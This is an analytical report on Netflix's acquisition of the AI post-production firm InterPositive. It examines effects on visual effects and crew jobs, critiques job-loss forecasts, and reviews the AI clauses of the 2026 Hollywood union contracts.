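Affleck was more relaxed about this. He told Rogan that people needed to protect their names and likenesses, but that the laws to do it "already exist", and that he couldn't sell Rogan's picture without being sued. He is right about the simple case of a face on a product, but American likeness law differs from state to state. McConaughey's lawyers presumably thought the existing protection wasn't enough, since they tried something so experimental.

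The objection to McConaughey's advice was that few actors could use it. One social media user, quoted by The Daily Dot, called him "one of the vanishingly few people on planet earth" who could sell a voice and likeness. Reddick, Ferrell and colleagues (2026) ask in *Trademarking Oneself*, a teaching note for business students, what happens when only the wealthy or famous can afford such protection. Legal fees are only part of the problem, because an American trademark normally has to be in use in trade, and an unknown actor has no catchphrase on any product. She would get more from general rules, set by law or by the union contracts that cover digital replicas (AI-made copies of a performer's face, voice or movement). Morgan Freeman, whose voice people have imitated for years, is campaigning for rules on consent and pay, according to Lake (2026) in *Morgan Freeman says AI should do 'what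 we actually are dreaming of doing'*.

Other users pointed out that McConaughey stood to profit if everyone believed AI was inevitable. That is a real conflict of interest, but he had announced the investment three months before he gave the advice. He told actors to take control of their voices and license them if they liked, which is roughly what ElevenLabs sells. Because his advice matches his conduct, it's difficult to call him a hypocrite, even for someone who thinks the advice is bad.

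### Copying yourself and copying a film

Writers who mention both men mostly do so in passing. Fore lists McConaughey, Cameron and Lyonne in a heading about Hollywood figures who are learning to embrace AI, and notes that they differ over how the industry should use and regulate it. Siegler, commenting on Affleck's Rogan interview, named Affleck, Damon and McConaughey as stars who might not want to sell AI versions of themselves, and predicted that actors trying to break through would do it first. Siegler was roughly right about McConaughey, who had already cloned his voice by then but hadn't put it up for hire.

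Barmack more usefully separates production tools, which clean up or adjust footage, from synthetic performances, in which a digital double stands in for an actor. InterPositive mostly belongs with the production tools and McConaughey's clone with the synthetic performances. Yet The Ankler's Instagram post, as Winston quotes it, described Affleck's deal as a sign of a future "in which performers are essentially IP", meaning intellectual property that somebody can own and license. That fits Caine's place in the marketplace very well but fits InterPositive poorly, because the company doesn't license anyone's likeness.

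| | InterPositive | McConaughey's newsletter | Caine's marketplace listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the AI copy? | The look of a production, including the people in its footage | His voice | His voice |
| Who consents? | Whoever controls the footage, and the actors where a contract or Netflix's rules require it | McConaughey | Caine or his representatives, for each project |
| Who gets the money? | The company's former owners, from the sale | McConaughey, if his stake in ElevenLabs gains value | Caine and ElevenLabs, on terms they haven't published |
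| Whose work might it replace? | Visual effects artists and crews who would film reshoots | A Spanish-speaking narrator | Narrators and other voice actors |

The ventures differ most on consent. McConaughey's clone copies one person, who asked for it and can stop using it. A production model trains on a film's dailies, which contain the work of perhaps several hundred people, including the actors, cinematographer, costume designer and set painters. Most of them will have no say because the company that hired them owns the results. Affleck can promise that a film's model learns only from that film, but this protects productions from each other without giving the people who made the film the sort of veto that Caine has.

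Crews whose footage trains InterPositive's software may not get any of the money either. Slane points out that Affleck and Damon's Artists Equity is unusual because it shares profits with everyone on a film, down to part-time production assistants. Netflix's announcement mentions no such arrangement for these crews. Affleck describes benefits there that "flow directly back to the story", not payments to the crew.

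McConaughey is both a customer of ElevenLabs and an investor in it, and the two roles have different implications for jobs. As a customer, he hardly threatens anyone's work, since he might have hired a Spanish-speaking narrator or might never have made the Spanish edition. But as an investor, he has a share in everything the company sells, and Quartz notes that ordinary users can clone their own voices or choose one from a shared library. Any of them might once have paid an actor to read the script. InterPositive has the same effect on different workers. The Next Web observed that it speeds up relighting, compositing (combining separate images into one shot) and continuity work, which employ many effects staff, rather than producing the synthetic actors and machine-written scripts that unions have worried about most.

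No Film School feared that companies would choose famous voices and put many ordinary voice actors out of work. The site suggested helping these actors make and license their own clones. That might work for actors whose voices clients already ask for, although a clone that can record all day also lowers the price of a recording. Effects artists don't have this option, because audiences and advertisers can't recognise who removed a wire or matched the light in two shots, and the artist's employer or client normally owns the finished work. "Own yourself" is therefore advice for people with a recognisable identity to sell, which most of the people whose work InterPositive changes don't have.

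## Does the technology threaten visual effects and post-production workers?

InterPositive's software could speed up colour grading, relighting and continuity repair, and much of this work is done far from Hollywood. In April 2026 Indranil Ghosh argued in Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, that the deal put visual effects workers across the world at risk. According to *Between a bot and a hard place*, a newspaper version of his article in The Express Tribune, artists in India, South Korea, the Philippines and Latin America now do this work frame by frame.

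India is probably the most exposed country. Joseph Bell, who compiles an atlas of the effects industry, told Rest of World that more than 90 per cent of Hollywood's rotoscoping takes place there. According to VFX Voice's *The Indian VFX Industry*, Mumbai has more effects workers than any other city, and domestic clients provide only 10 to 15 per cent of the Indian industry's revenue. If American streamers needed less tracing and cleanup, Indian studios would have few domestic clients to make up for the lost work.

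Mohsin Kazi, a compositing supervisor at DNEG, the effects company behind *Dune* and *Interstellar*, expected beginners to suffer most. He told Rest of World that if AI takes over clean-up, relighting and basic compositing, it will affect the jobs "where artists traditionally learn by doing". Bell was calmer. He thought AI would reach that point "sooner than later" but said that it "hasn't swept away those jobs yet". He also expected it to create some jobs, though perhaps fewer and different ones.

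Both men know the industry well, and neither predicted how many jobs would be lost. The article's numbers are less reliable. It puts the world's visual effects workforce at more than two million, but the scale on the world map in Bell's *Visual Effects World Atlas 2024* (2024) stops at 6,953 workers per hub. It would take almost 290 hubs of that size to reach two million. The article's figure probably includes animation, games or other related work.

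The article also says that Technicolor's Indian studios closed "weeks before the acquisition", but Technicolor, a large effects company based in Paris, closed them in February 2025, a year before Netflix bought InterPositive. About 3,000 people lost their jobs according to the article, or 2,000 according to VFX Voice. Technicolor failed because of debt, so the closure is poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs. But the workers got no notice or severance, which shows how little protection they had. Indian artists have no equivalent of Hollywood's union contracts, and Kazi said they mostly discuss AI informally among themselves.

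An Indian studio's prospects may also depend on whether it gets the software. Netflix hasn't said whether outside effects studios count as the "creative partners" who will have access to it. Studios that get the tools could finish the same shots with fewer artists, while the rest could lose the shots if Netflix does the work in-house. On 12 March, a week after announcing the deal, Netflix opened an Eyeline facility in Hyderabad. Some of the in-house work will therefore probably stay in India, though different artists may do it.

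### What the figure of 118,500 jobs counts

Ghosh's most alarming claim is that as many as 118,500 US positions "could be lost" within three years. The number comes from *Future Unscripted*, a report that the consulting firm CVL Economics published in January 2024. Four groups commissioned it: the Animation Guild (a union), the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the Animation Guild planned to use the results in bargaining. The groups stood to benefit from a large number, but the managers who answered the report's questions had no obvious reason to help them.

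CVL Economics surveyed 300 managers, from middle managers to chief executives, in six entertainment industries between 17 November and 22 December 2023. The film and television results come from half of them, including 30 people from radio and television broadcasting.

In the survey, CVL Economics asked managers whether generative AI would consolidate job titles in their divisions over the next three years, replace them, or do neither. No option allowed for AI increasing the number of people in a job. CVL Economics then asked what percentage of jobs the managers expected AI to consolidate or replace, and combined the answers with employment statistics and job advertisements. It concluded that AI would "disrupt" 21.4 per cent of the 555,000 American jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or roughly 118,500 jobs.

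A disrupted job is one in which AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant share of the tasks. For example, a compositor who used to paint out wires all day might still have her job but spend half the day checking the software's attempts. CVL Economics warned that its total of about 204,000 disrupted jobs across entertainment did not necessarily mean that many losses. It also made no estimate of new jobs, although 94 per cent of the managers expected AI to create new roles or job titles. The count could be too low, however, because it leaves out freelancers, who do a large share of creative work.

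Ghosh was therefore wrong to treat the figure as a forecast of job losses, but the mistake is easy to make because CVL Economics called the same jobs "disrupted", "displaced" and "affected" in different places.

Ghosh also repeated the survey's finding that AI had already helped about 75 per cent of the managers to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs. This is hard to believe, because only 25 per cent said their company had a generative AI programme in place, and another 47 per cent said theirs was planning one or in the early stages. Together that is 72 per cent, less than the share who reported an effect on jobs. Some managers may have been thinking of staff who used ChatGPT on their own, but the finding is weak evidence that AI was cutting jobs on a large scale in 2023.

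The survey is also a poor guide to how InterPositive might affect jobs. About a third of the film and television managers expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers, but nobody has said that InterPositive does either job. About a quarter expected AI to displace compositors, whose work is much closer to what the software does.

### The forecast comes due

The three-year forecast runs through the end of 2026. Hollywood has lost jobs. American employment in film and sound recording was 337,400 in March, down from 350,700 a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) reports that employment in film and video was recently about 100,000 below its peak.

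Many of the 100,000 lost jobs had probably gone before the managers made their forecast, so the loss does not confirm their figure of 118,500, even though the two numbers are close. Employment peaked in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than a year before CVL Economics carried out its survey.

Figures for Los Angeles show the timing more clearly. FRED's *All Employees*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the average number of film and sound recording jobs there in each year:

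| Year | Jobs in Los Angeles |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 149,900 |
| 2023 | 109,800 |
| 2024 | 109,600 |
| 2025 | 101,100 |

Los Angeles lost 48,800 jobs in three years, more than four fifths of them between 2022 and 2023. The Hollywood strikes took place in 2023, and OpenAI didn't show Sora to the public until February 2024. AI could have contributed more to the later losses. People Matters cites state data showing that Los Angeles County lost another 6,700 of these jobs in the year to May 2026.

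But filming has fallen even faster than employment. The Washington Times (2026) reports that crews worked 36,792 shoot days in Los Angeles in 2022 and 19,694 in 2025, a drop of 46 per cent. Employment fell by 33 per cent over the same period. Television production fell the most, from 18,560 days in 2021 to 6,582 in 2025, according to KFGO. Effects artists and editors have less work when less is filmed, so the fall in production could explain the job losses even if AI played no part.

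AI may still have eliminated some jobs. The official figures combine effects artists with set builders, recording engineers and cinema staff, so the loss of a few thousand compositing jobs would barely show. Otis College (2026) blames "structural changes" for California's creative job losses, a term that could cover AI but also many other causes. The data make it unlikely that AI caused most of Hollywood's slump up to 2025. They are of little use for judging its effect on rotoscoping, because most of those jobs were never in California and the figures leave out workers in Mumbai.

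### "I'm still rotoing"

Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, in *The limits of disruption* (2026), interviewed twelve visual effects artists, all with credits on Hollywood productions, for between half an hour and an hour each. They also collected 26 news articles from January to June 2025, then labelled passages in the interviews and articles and grouped them into themes. They wanted to compare what the press and executives said about AI with what artists did in their daily work.

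The gap was widest for beginners. Executives in the news articles said AI was already automating rotoscoping or soon would. A junior artist whom the researchers call Tobias had heard the same thing, "and then I look at my day and I'm still rotoing". Another junior, Marcus, said much the same. He was trying to learn the new tools but wasn't convinced they were worth his time. But a senior freelancer thought AI could get "about 75 percent of the way there" on rotoscoping before an artist refined the result.

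Several artists explained why AI images rarely ended up in finished films. A studio normally builds an effects shot in layers, so that someone can darken the sky without touching the actor. The generators they had tried produced a single flat picture, so if the sky was good but the middle distance was wrong, the artist had to regenerate the whole picture, with no guarantee of a better result. Faces and lighting also changed from one shot to the next. In Narayan and colleagues' earlier manuscript, one artist said that the systems worked best at a resolution of 720p and often needed compressed files, which lose much of the light and colour information that film studios rely on.

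AI sometimes made more work. Julian, who owns an effects studio, used AI images to get an idea approved, and then his artists "had to rebuild everything properly" with ordinary software. He did save time by using AI to test solutions to a technical problem before taking anyone off another job, though junior staff continued tracing.

Narayan and colleagues concluded that AI was changing effects work unevenly and was not simply replacing artists. This is believable for early 2025, but they interviewed only twelve people, two of them juniors. Many others declined an interview because they were frustrated with the industry, so the study may have missed some of those who were doing worst. The researchers warn against treating the sample as representative.

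The findings are also less reassuring about InterPositive than about AI in general. Artists complained that the tools couldn't keep a scene consistent, and studios wouldn't put a client's footage into a public model. InterPositive trains its model on a production's own dailies, which is meant to avoid both problems. If this works as Affleck says, it removes some of the obstacles that kept Tobias rotoscoping.

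There is reason to doubt that this will happen quickly. The people Narayan and colleagues interviewed already had access to CopyCat, a tool that artists can train on their own shots. One supervisor thought that artists who had used older effects software would find CopyCat familiar, but the juniors were still tracing shapes by hand.

Newer evidence is thin and comes mostly from the trade press and from people who run effects companies or sell software to them. In *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX*, Hogg (2026) wrote in January that AI had so far affected only concept work. That was probably too cautious even then, and by the autumn Affleck said he had used AI for many things in *Animals*. In *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*, Lang (2026) reports on an October panel of seven studio executives, where Shawn Walsh of the effects company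 Cinesite said the industry would still need artists for some time to handle the change "to whatever we're transitioning to". He meant this to be reassuring, but he didn't say how many artists the industry would need after the transition.

### Half the hours, twice the shots?

The usual reply to these fears is that cheaper effects will create more work. Narayan and colleagues quote Christopher Nichols of the software company Chaos, who expects "fewer artists per project but more projects in general". McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* says more cautiously that total supply and demand for content could rise if AI has effects similar to those of earlier changes in production and distribution technology.

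If a hypothetical effects studio finishes 1,000 shots a year and a new tool halves the time each one takes, the studio needs 2,000 shots a year to keep all its artists busy. If the tool saves a tenth of the time, the studio needs 11 per cent more shots than before, and if it saves four fifths, the studio needs five times as many as before.

Extra films seem unlikely to supply all this work. Suppose effects make up a fifth of a film's budget and the tool halves their cost. The actors, sets and crew cost as much as before, so the film becomes 10 per cent cheaper. A company that spends the same total can then make 11 per cent more films. But each film needs half as many effects hours, so total effects hours still fall by 44 per cent.

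Recent production figures weaken the reply further. KFGO reports that newly started American productions fell from 251 in 2021 to 159. Doubling the lower number would give 318, well above the level of the streaming boom. Kimberly Owczarski, the media scholar who thought Affleck's reputation would help the deal, told Rest of World that an increase "seems unlikely" because production has been shrinking around the world. She is probably right, although the decline doesn't prove that cheaper effects have no influence, since production might have fallen further without them.

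The software company Foundry is more optimistic. In October, its director of AI research products argued that automation frees artists for more sophisticated work at a time when demand for content has never been stronger (Cherbetji, 2026, *why AI orchestration is vital for VFX studios using open-source models*). But the American figures suggest that studios aren't paying for more productions, even though people may well want to watch more than ever. InterPositive would also make effects cheaper only for Netflix, so any extra productions would have to come from Netflix.

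The reply is stronger if each film gets more effects. Narayan and colleagues describe how effects began partly as a cheap substitute for dangerous or impractical stunts and became central to Hollywood production. If a studio keeps its effects budget and wages the same, it can buy as many hours of work as before and get twice as many shots, so a director who could once afford to fix 100 shots might ask for 200. This would fit Bela Bajaria's claim that Netflix mostly wants the tools to make films better.

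Lower costs will surely create some additional effects work, but InterPositive's tools are largely for repairs, such as removing wires, and a film needs only a limited number of those. Directors' demand for elaborate effects, such as dragons, is probably harder to satisfy. The outcome also depends on whether Netflix spends its savings on more effects or keeps the money, and it hasn't promised either.

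Even if the total number of hours holds up, beginners could lose badly. Suppose that 6 of the 20 hours on each shot in the invented studio go to tracing and cleanup, which juniors do, and that the tool halves only those hours. Each shot now takes 17 hours, so the studio needs about 1,176 shots to get back to 20,000 hours:

| | Before the tool, 1,000 shots | With the tool, 1,000 shots | With the tool, 1,176 shots |
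|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing and cleanup | 6,000 hours | 3,000 hours | about 3,500 hours |
| Other effects work | 14,000 hours | 14,000 hours | about 16,500 hours |
| Total | 20,000 hours | 17,000 hours | about 20,000 hours |

An 18 per cent rise in shots is much more plausible than a doubling. With that rise, the studio would employ as many people as before, but its juniors would lose about 40 per cent of their hours while its experienced artists had more to do. Kazi's warning about entry-level work could therefore come true even if Nichols is right about the industry as a whole.

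Losing entry-level jobs would eventually hurt the studios too. Narayan and colleagues found that AI's output still needed artists with enough judgement to correct it, which many had developed by doing the dull work first. CVL Economics warned that fewer entry-level jobs now would mean fewer qualified people for senior positions over the next 10 to 20 years.

Companies have also started with simple work. According to McGowan, BOT VFX began in Chennai, India, in 2008, doing rotoscoping and other detailed work for clients. It grew into a full effects company and worked on *Dune*. A similar start-up today might find that software already does much of the simple work BOT VFX began with.

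## What did the unions say, and what do their 2026 contracts cover?

Hollywood's unions said almost nothing in public about the purchase. IATSE, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees, represents many of the American film workers whose jobs InterPositive might change, including camera operators, lighting technicians and editors. The union told NPR that it does not comment on mergers and acquisitions, Michigan Public reported. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) don't appear to have commented on the deal. Neither do the Editors Guild and the Animation Guild, both IATSE branches.

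Two of these unions had said much more in December 2025, when Netflix agreed to buy Warner Bros. The WGA said that purchase "must be blocked", according to Fortune (2025), and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Says Netflix’s WBD Deal ‘Raises Many Serious Questions’* reported that the actors' union promised a thorough analysis. The Warner deal would have merged two of Hollywood's biggest employers, while InterPositive had sixteen staff, so the unions had little reason to care who owned it. They had more reason to care how Netflix would use the software, and some of them were about to negotiate with Netflix over AI.

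### A purchase in the middle of contract talks

SAG-AFTRA was in its fourth week of contract talks with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streamers, when Netflix announced the purchase. The talks began on 9 February and paused on 15 March, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Netflix once had a separate agreement with the actors, but SAG-AFTRA announced that Netflix would join the AMPTP's bargaining group, and the industry-wide contract now applies to the company.

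The writers went next and, after about three weeks, reached a deal on 4 April that Fortune (2026) called a surprise. The actors resumed talks on 27 April and settled on 2 May, and the directors settled on 9 June. All three unions already had AI rules in their contracts from 2023 and wanted stronger ones. The Next Web thought Netflix had released its video with Affleck to preempt the obvious question of whether the company was automating jobs it had recently agreed to protect.

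Rest of World reported in April that IATSE was bargaining too, but this seems to be a mistake. The IATSE (2024) memorandum shows that the union's main studio contract and its agreement for productions elsewhere in the country both run until 31 July 2027. TheWrap's *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (2026) quotes the AMPTP as calling its spring bargaining "complete" after deals with only the directors, writers and actors. The crews therefore had no new contract to negotiate in the spring when Netflix bought a tool for doing some of their work.

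### "Significant additional value"

The best-known AI rule in the new actors' contract covers synthetic performers, which are AI-made figures that have no human voice and fill a role for which nobody hired an actor. Producers say they don't intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to show that it adds this value compared with both a real actor in person and a digital replica of that actor, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which reproduces parts of the union's summary.

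A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over it. If the producer breaks the rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned. The union had been expected to propose something simpler, which was that producers pay into a fund what a human actor would have cost. This idea was known as the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called it a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

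Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that the uncertainty deters companies because they can't know what an arbitrator will decide. Critics inside the union thought the phrase was too vague to hold up, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*, which also pointed out that SAG-AFTRA can't strike over AI until 2030. The rule probably protects small parts better than its critics think. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and few producers would spend that long arguing to avoid paying an actor for two lines. But a studio that wanted a synthetic star for a ten-film series might be willing to.

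Members approved the contract by 91.42 per cent to 8.58, on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Roughly 18 per cent of those eligible voted for it. With turnout this low, it is hard to tell whether most actors were satisfied with the AI terms or had not followed them. The vote also covered pay and a merger of two pension plans.

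This rule hardly matters for InterPositive, because its software alters footage of actors the production has already hired, which leaves no role for a synthetic performer to fill. The rule might apply if someone used the software to add invented customers to an empty café in the background.

### Replicas without a scan

A less famous clause in the 2026 contract is much more relevant to InterPositive. The 2023 contract gave actors rights over digital replicas, and SAG-AFTRA mostly explained these rights in terms of scanning, where cameras record an actor from every side. But software can now learn an actor's appearance from a film's ordinary footage. The 2026 clause makes clear that all the same protections apply to replicas made this way.

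InterPositive trains on a production's dailies, the kind of footage the clause describes. The actors agreed their terms two months after Netflix bought the company, but neither side has said that the purchase led to those terms. They could also be a response to other software, since plenty of it can copy a face from ordinary footage.

The union's summary doesn't settle when the protection begins, which may be the most important open question about how the contract applies to InterPositive. A production model can generate pictures of every actor in the dailies, but it may only become a replica of an actor when someone asks it for that actor's likeness. If an arbitrator decided that the model itself was a replica, Netflix would need consent from the whole cast before training it and would have to restrict access to it. If only the generated image counts, Netflix could train the model freely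 and ask for consent later.

### Which uses need an actor's consent?

The 2023 contract also has a long list of exceptions, which the union says exist so producers can "fix it in post". According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a producer doesn't need consent to alter a performance for purposes such as continuity, clarity, timing, visual effects or "an adjustment in dialogue". Many of the uses InterPositive advertises match or closely resemble these exceptions.

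A producer can relight a face to match the light between two shots without asking the actor or paying her, because that is a continuity repair. The same goes for cropping a shot. Simulating a new camera position is slightly less clear, because the software has to generate what the real camera didn't see. But the actor's movements and words are still the ones she performed, so she would probably have no right to refuse.

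The difficult case is a missing shot that shows an actor, such as the younger sister's close-up in the invented kitchen scene, when she hears about the sale. Except for minor changes, a producer needs an actor's consent for new footage that she didn't perform. Her lawyer would say that no camera recorded this expression. The producer's lawyer would reply that she did perform the moment, in the wide shot, and that the producer can use a replica without further consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded".

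The 2026 contract helps her a little. "Scripted" now refers only to a script that the actor received by the last day she performed the scene. If her pages said that the sister looks shocked, the producer has a decent argument for generating a shocked face. If he decides months later that the sister should smile because she secretly knew about the sale, he can't write a new page and call the smile scripted, so he would need the actor's consent.

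He probably wouldn't have to pay her, though. Under the 2023 terms, an actor gets nothing extra when a producer uses her replica in a scene she also performed in person. If the replica appears in a scene she never filmed, the producer has to estimate how many days she would have worked and pay her for each at her daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. Even then, an actor whose fee already covers those days gets no more. SAG-AFTRA gives the example of a major guest role on a one-hour show, where the actor works three days and her replica is used for the equivalent of another three for the same fee.

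Affleck didn't list replacing spoken lines among the uses in the video, although other companies sell software for it and the union's rules cover voices as well as faces. Clearing up a mumbled word would count as a repair. A new line that changes what a character says would normally need the actor's consent, but "an adjustment in dialogue" doesn't, and the contract sets no word count to separate the two. Its rule on dubbing into other languages is firmer. Producers can currently use a replica to dub an actor without asking her, but they will lose that right for films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027. This could matter a great deal to Netflix, which shows the same series around the world.

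| Use | Does the actor have to consent? | Is she paid extra? |
|---|---|---|
| Relighting her face | No | No |
| Cropping a shot or changing its angle | Probably not | No |
| Generating a missing close-up that matches her script | Open to argument | Probably not |
| Generating a reaction that wasn't in her script | Yes | Probably not, if she performed in the scene |
| Generating a scene she never filmed | Yes | Yes, unless her fee already covers the days |
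| Repairing a line she spoke | No | No |
| Giving her a substantially new line | Yes | Probably not, if she performed in the scene |
| Removing a wire or changing the background behind her | No | No |

The right to consent can also protect actors less than it seems to, because a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica, as SAG-AFTRA admits in its *FAQs on AI*. But the producer must give a "reasonably specific" description of the use, and nobody knows on the day of hiring which shots the crew will miss. Missing shots usually turn up in the edit, when the actor has finished and the producer can no longer threaten to cast someone else. An actor may therefore have more bargaining power over InterPositive's most controversial function, creating missing shots, than over a scan at the start of the job.

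The employer owns the replica, but the actor's consent covers only one project. A producer must ask again before using the replica in another film, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024). Netflix couldn't legitimately use one series' production model to generate the same actor in another series without asking her again, though it could presumably reuse what the model had learned about lighting kitchens.

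### The director's say over generated footage

The new directors' contract gives directors some protection that Netflix's published AI rules don't. The DGA (2026) says the contract "establishes Director's control over AI-generated footage". It also renews the 2023 rule that a person must do directors' work, and creates an employer-funded training programme. Members ratified the contract in June, and it lasts until 30 June 2030.

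How much protection this gives depends on what "control" means. The Miami Herald's *DGA’s board backs tentative contract with major studios* describes the rule as a requirement that directors "oversee" AI-made footage, which sounds weaker. A director without final cut might supervise how the software generates the younger sister's face but still be unable to keep the shot out of the film. The guild's announcement doesn't cover what happens after she hands over her version. Still, a producer would find it harder to have the close-up made without telling her. This is also the only one of the three contracts that gives anyone a say over a generated shot with no actor in it, such as the empty hallway. The rule probably doesn't apply to simple relighting, unless altered footage also counts as "AI-generated".

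### What did writers have to fear?

InterPositive's AI doesn't write scripts, so writers had less to fear from it than actors or crews did. The new WGA contract, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, keeps the 2023 AI rules, which have little to do with InterPositive's kind of work, such as removing wires. A writer can choose to use AI, but a company can't make her use it, according to GameSpot's *Everything Hollywood Writers Got In Their New Contract* (2023). The guild can also challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, according to DLA Piper (2023).

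A writer might reasonably worry about her story, however. If the producer of the kitchen scene generates a knowing smile for the younger sister, he has changed the plot without adding dialogue. In the past he might have needed a reshoot, and a reshoot with new lines would have meant work for a writer. A generated smile involves no writing for the WGA contract to cover. Editors have always been able to change a story by rearranging shots, but software makes the problem somewhat worse. The writer's best protection would be the actor's consent, which the producer needs because the smile wasn't in the script.

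Training data is the other possible worry, because a production model trains on people performing a script and so learns indirectly from the writer's work. According to the WGA's summary, a new rule in the 2026 contract requires companies to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts, or the films made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any money for writers. RedShark News judged this weaker than what the actors got, because the companies don't have to pay. It thought the writers had traded AI enforcement for $321 million for their health plan. The WGA says $280 million of that is new money from the companies and some of the rest comes from the writers' parental leave fund.

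The rule almost certainly doesn't apply to InterPositive. Netflix owns both the footage and the software, so it can train the software without licensing the footage. The matching clause in the actors' contract is even narrower. It applies only when an unaffiliated company that is training an AI system for the public pays a producer. The directors' contract also has a notice rule for licensing. All three unions were bargaining over the possibility that studios would sell their archives to companies like OpenAI. A streamer that buys an AI company and trains its models in-house doesn't have to send any of these notices.

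The writers don't seem to have been very alarmed. They reached their deal a month after the purchase and approved it with 90.4 per cent of the vote. Health cover, which the WGA calls "a key focus" of the talks, was probably a more urgent concern for many of them.

### The crews' contract

Crews have the most at stake and the weakest AI terms. Under IATSE's *2024 2027 IA Basic Agreement*, a producer may require employees to use any AI system in their work. A writer can refuse to use a chatbot, but an editor whom Netflix told to use InterPositive could only ask to discuss it, if the schedule allowed. The Animation Guild's separate contract is similar. Its AI protections include notification and consultation (Los Angeles Times, 2024), but animators can't refuse to use generative AI, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee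 Members*.

IATSE did win some protections. Work that members do with AI remains union work, at union rates. The producer has to cover their legal costs if someone sues over the output, unless they were grossly negligent or broke the producer's rules. Nobody can require them to consent to a face or voice scan as a condition of the job, which is stronger protection than actors have. A producer also can't require an employee to supply prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee".

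Netflix could argue that this last rule doesn't apply, since Elizabeth Stone has said that InterPositive's tools don't run on text-to-video prompts. An arbitrator might still decide that an editor supplies a prompt when she marks a moment and picks a camera angle from a menu. But the arbitrator has no authority to prohibit or restrict the use of any AI system, so the union could win compensation for a displaced assistant and still be unable to stop Netflix from using the software.

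IATSE can ask Netflix to negotiate over the effects of AI on its members and to meet every quarter. At these meetings, each company must identify significant AI tools that it uses or intends to use. Up to eight union representatives can attend, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement, so IATSE may know much more about InterPositive than it can say in public. A "technological change" triggers extra protections for many crafts, but a producer can test an AI system on a real production for a time without the test counting as one. Netflix said in March that InterPositive's tool wasn't ready for every production, so its early uses might well have qualified as tests.

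Many visual effects artists don't have even this much. An article on the law firm Perkins Coie's site describes post-production workers as especially exposed because the limits on AI protect actors, writers and directors "but not other crew". Effects artists have only recently begun to win union contracts. In October 2026, those at Apple Studios got their first IATSE contract, which includes minimum wages, overtime rules and AI protections, according to *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract* (Lang, 2026).

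None of these contracts offers anything to effects artists in India. IATSE organises workers in the United States and Canada. Employers must tell the union before subcontracting work that its agreement covers, according to IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024), but that rule exists to protect American crews from losing work to outside companies. If Netflix moved wire removal from an Indian studio to InterPositive, none of the Hollywood agreements would require it to notify, consult or compensate anyone at that studio.

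IATSE can next renegotiate its terms in 2027, three years before the actors, writers and directors can reopen theirs, and it has started to prepare. In October, IATSE (2026) appointed Jillian Arnold, a video engineer who had chaired its AI subcommittee in the 2024 talks, as its first labour and technology intelligence officer. According to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE’s First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved* (2026), she will take part in contract negotiations and wants crew members to help create the AI tools they use. On 4 December, IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study how AI is affecting entertainment workers. When the union negotiates with the AMPTP, Netflix will have owned InterPositive for more than a year, and the union should know much more about which jobs the software has changed.

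## What did Ted Sarandos tell Politico about AI?

Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told Politico that AI should help people make better films and series, and that speed and savings would matter little if it didn't. Politico published the interview on 17 March 2026, twelve days after Netflix announced that it had bought InterPositive. Sarandos arrived in Brussels the same day to ask European regulators not to make their streaming rules too complicated, according to gmt8press' *Netflix co-CEO discusses AI movie production and dubbing* (2026).

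Politico's Carrie Budoff Brown asked Sarandos about AI and about Paramount's victory in the fight for Warner Bros. TheWrap reported his answers on Paramount's victory, President Trump and film tariffs, but didn't mention AI. Business Insider, which is in the same publishing group as Politico, gave the fullest account of his AI remarks in *How Netflix thinks AI can help it fight off rivals* (2026).

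### "Still requires writers and actors and lighting techs"

Sarandos said his focus was that AI "should be a creator tool", and he described it as a rapid step in the long evolution of production tools. He added, "I don't think faster and cheaper matters if it's not better," explaining that Netflix had to be better "every time out of the gate" because this was the most competitive time in the history of media. In gmt8press's version, he also said that AI lets creators do things that used to be impossible and that viewers care only whether something is good.

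He then said that good content "still requires writers and actors and lighting techs". He included lighting technicians even though relighting is one of the jobs that InterPositive's software does. Someone will still have to light the set, but a production that can correct its lighting later might hire fewer technicians or give them less time. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't mention visual effects artists, whose work the software probably changes most.

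Neither account quotes Sarandos as saying that AI "cannot" replace people. The closest is gmt8press, which quotes him as saying that InterPositive "won't replace writers, actors, or lighting technicians", a claim about one company's software and not AI in general. That quote may not be exact, because gmt8press's wording reads like a translation. Where Business Insider quotes him as calling AI "a rapid, important evolution" of production tools, gmt8press has "a rapid and significant upgrade".

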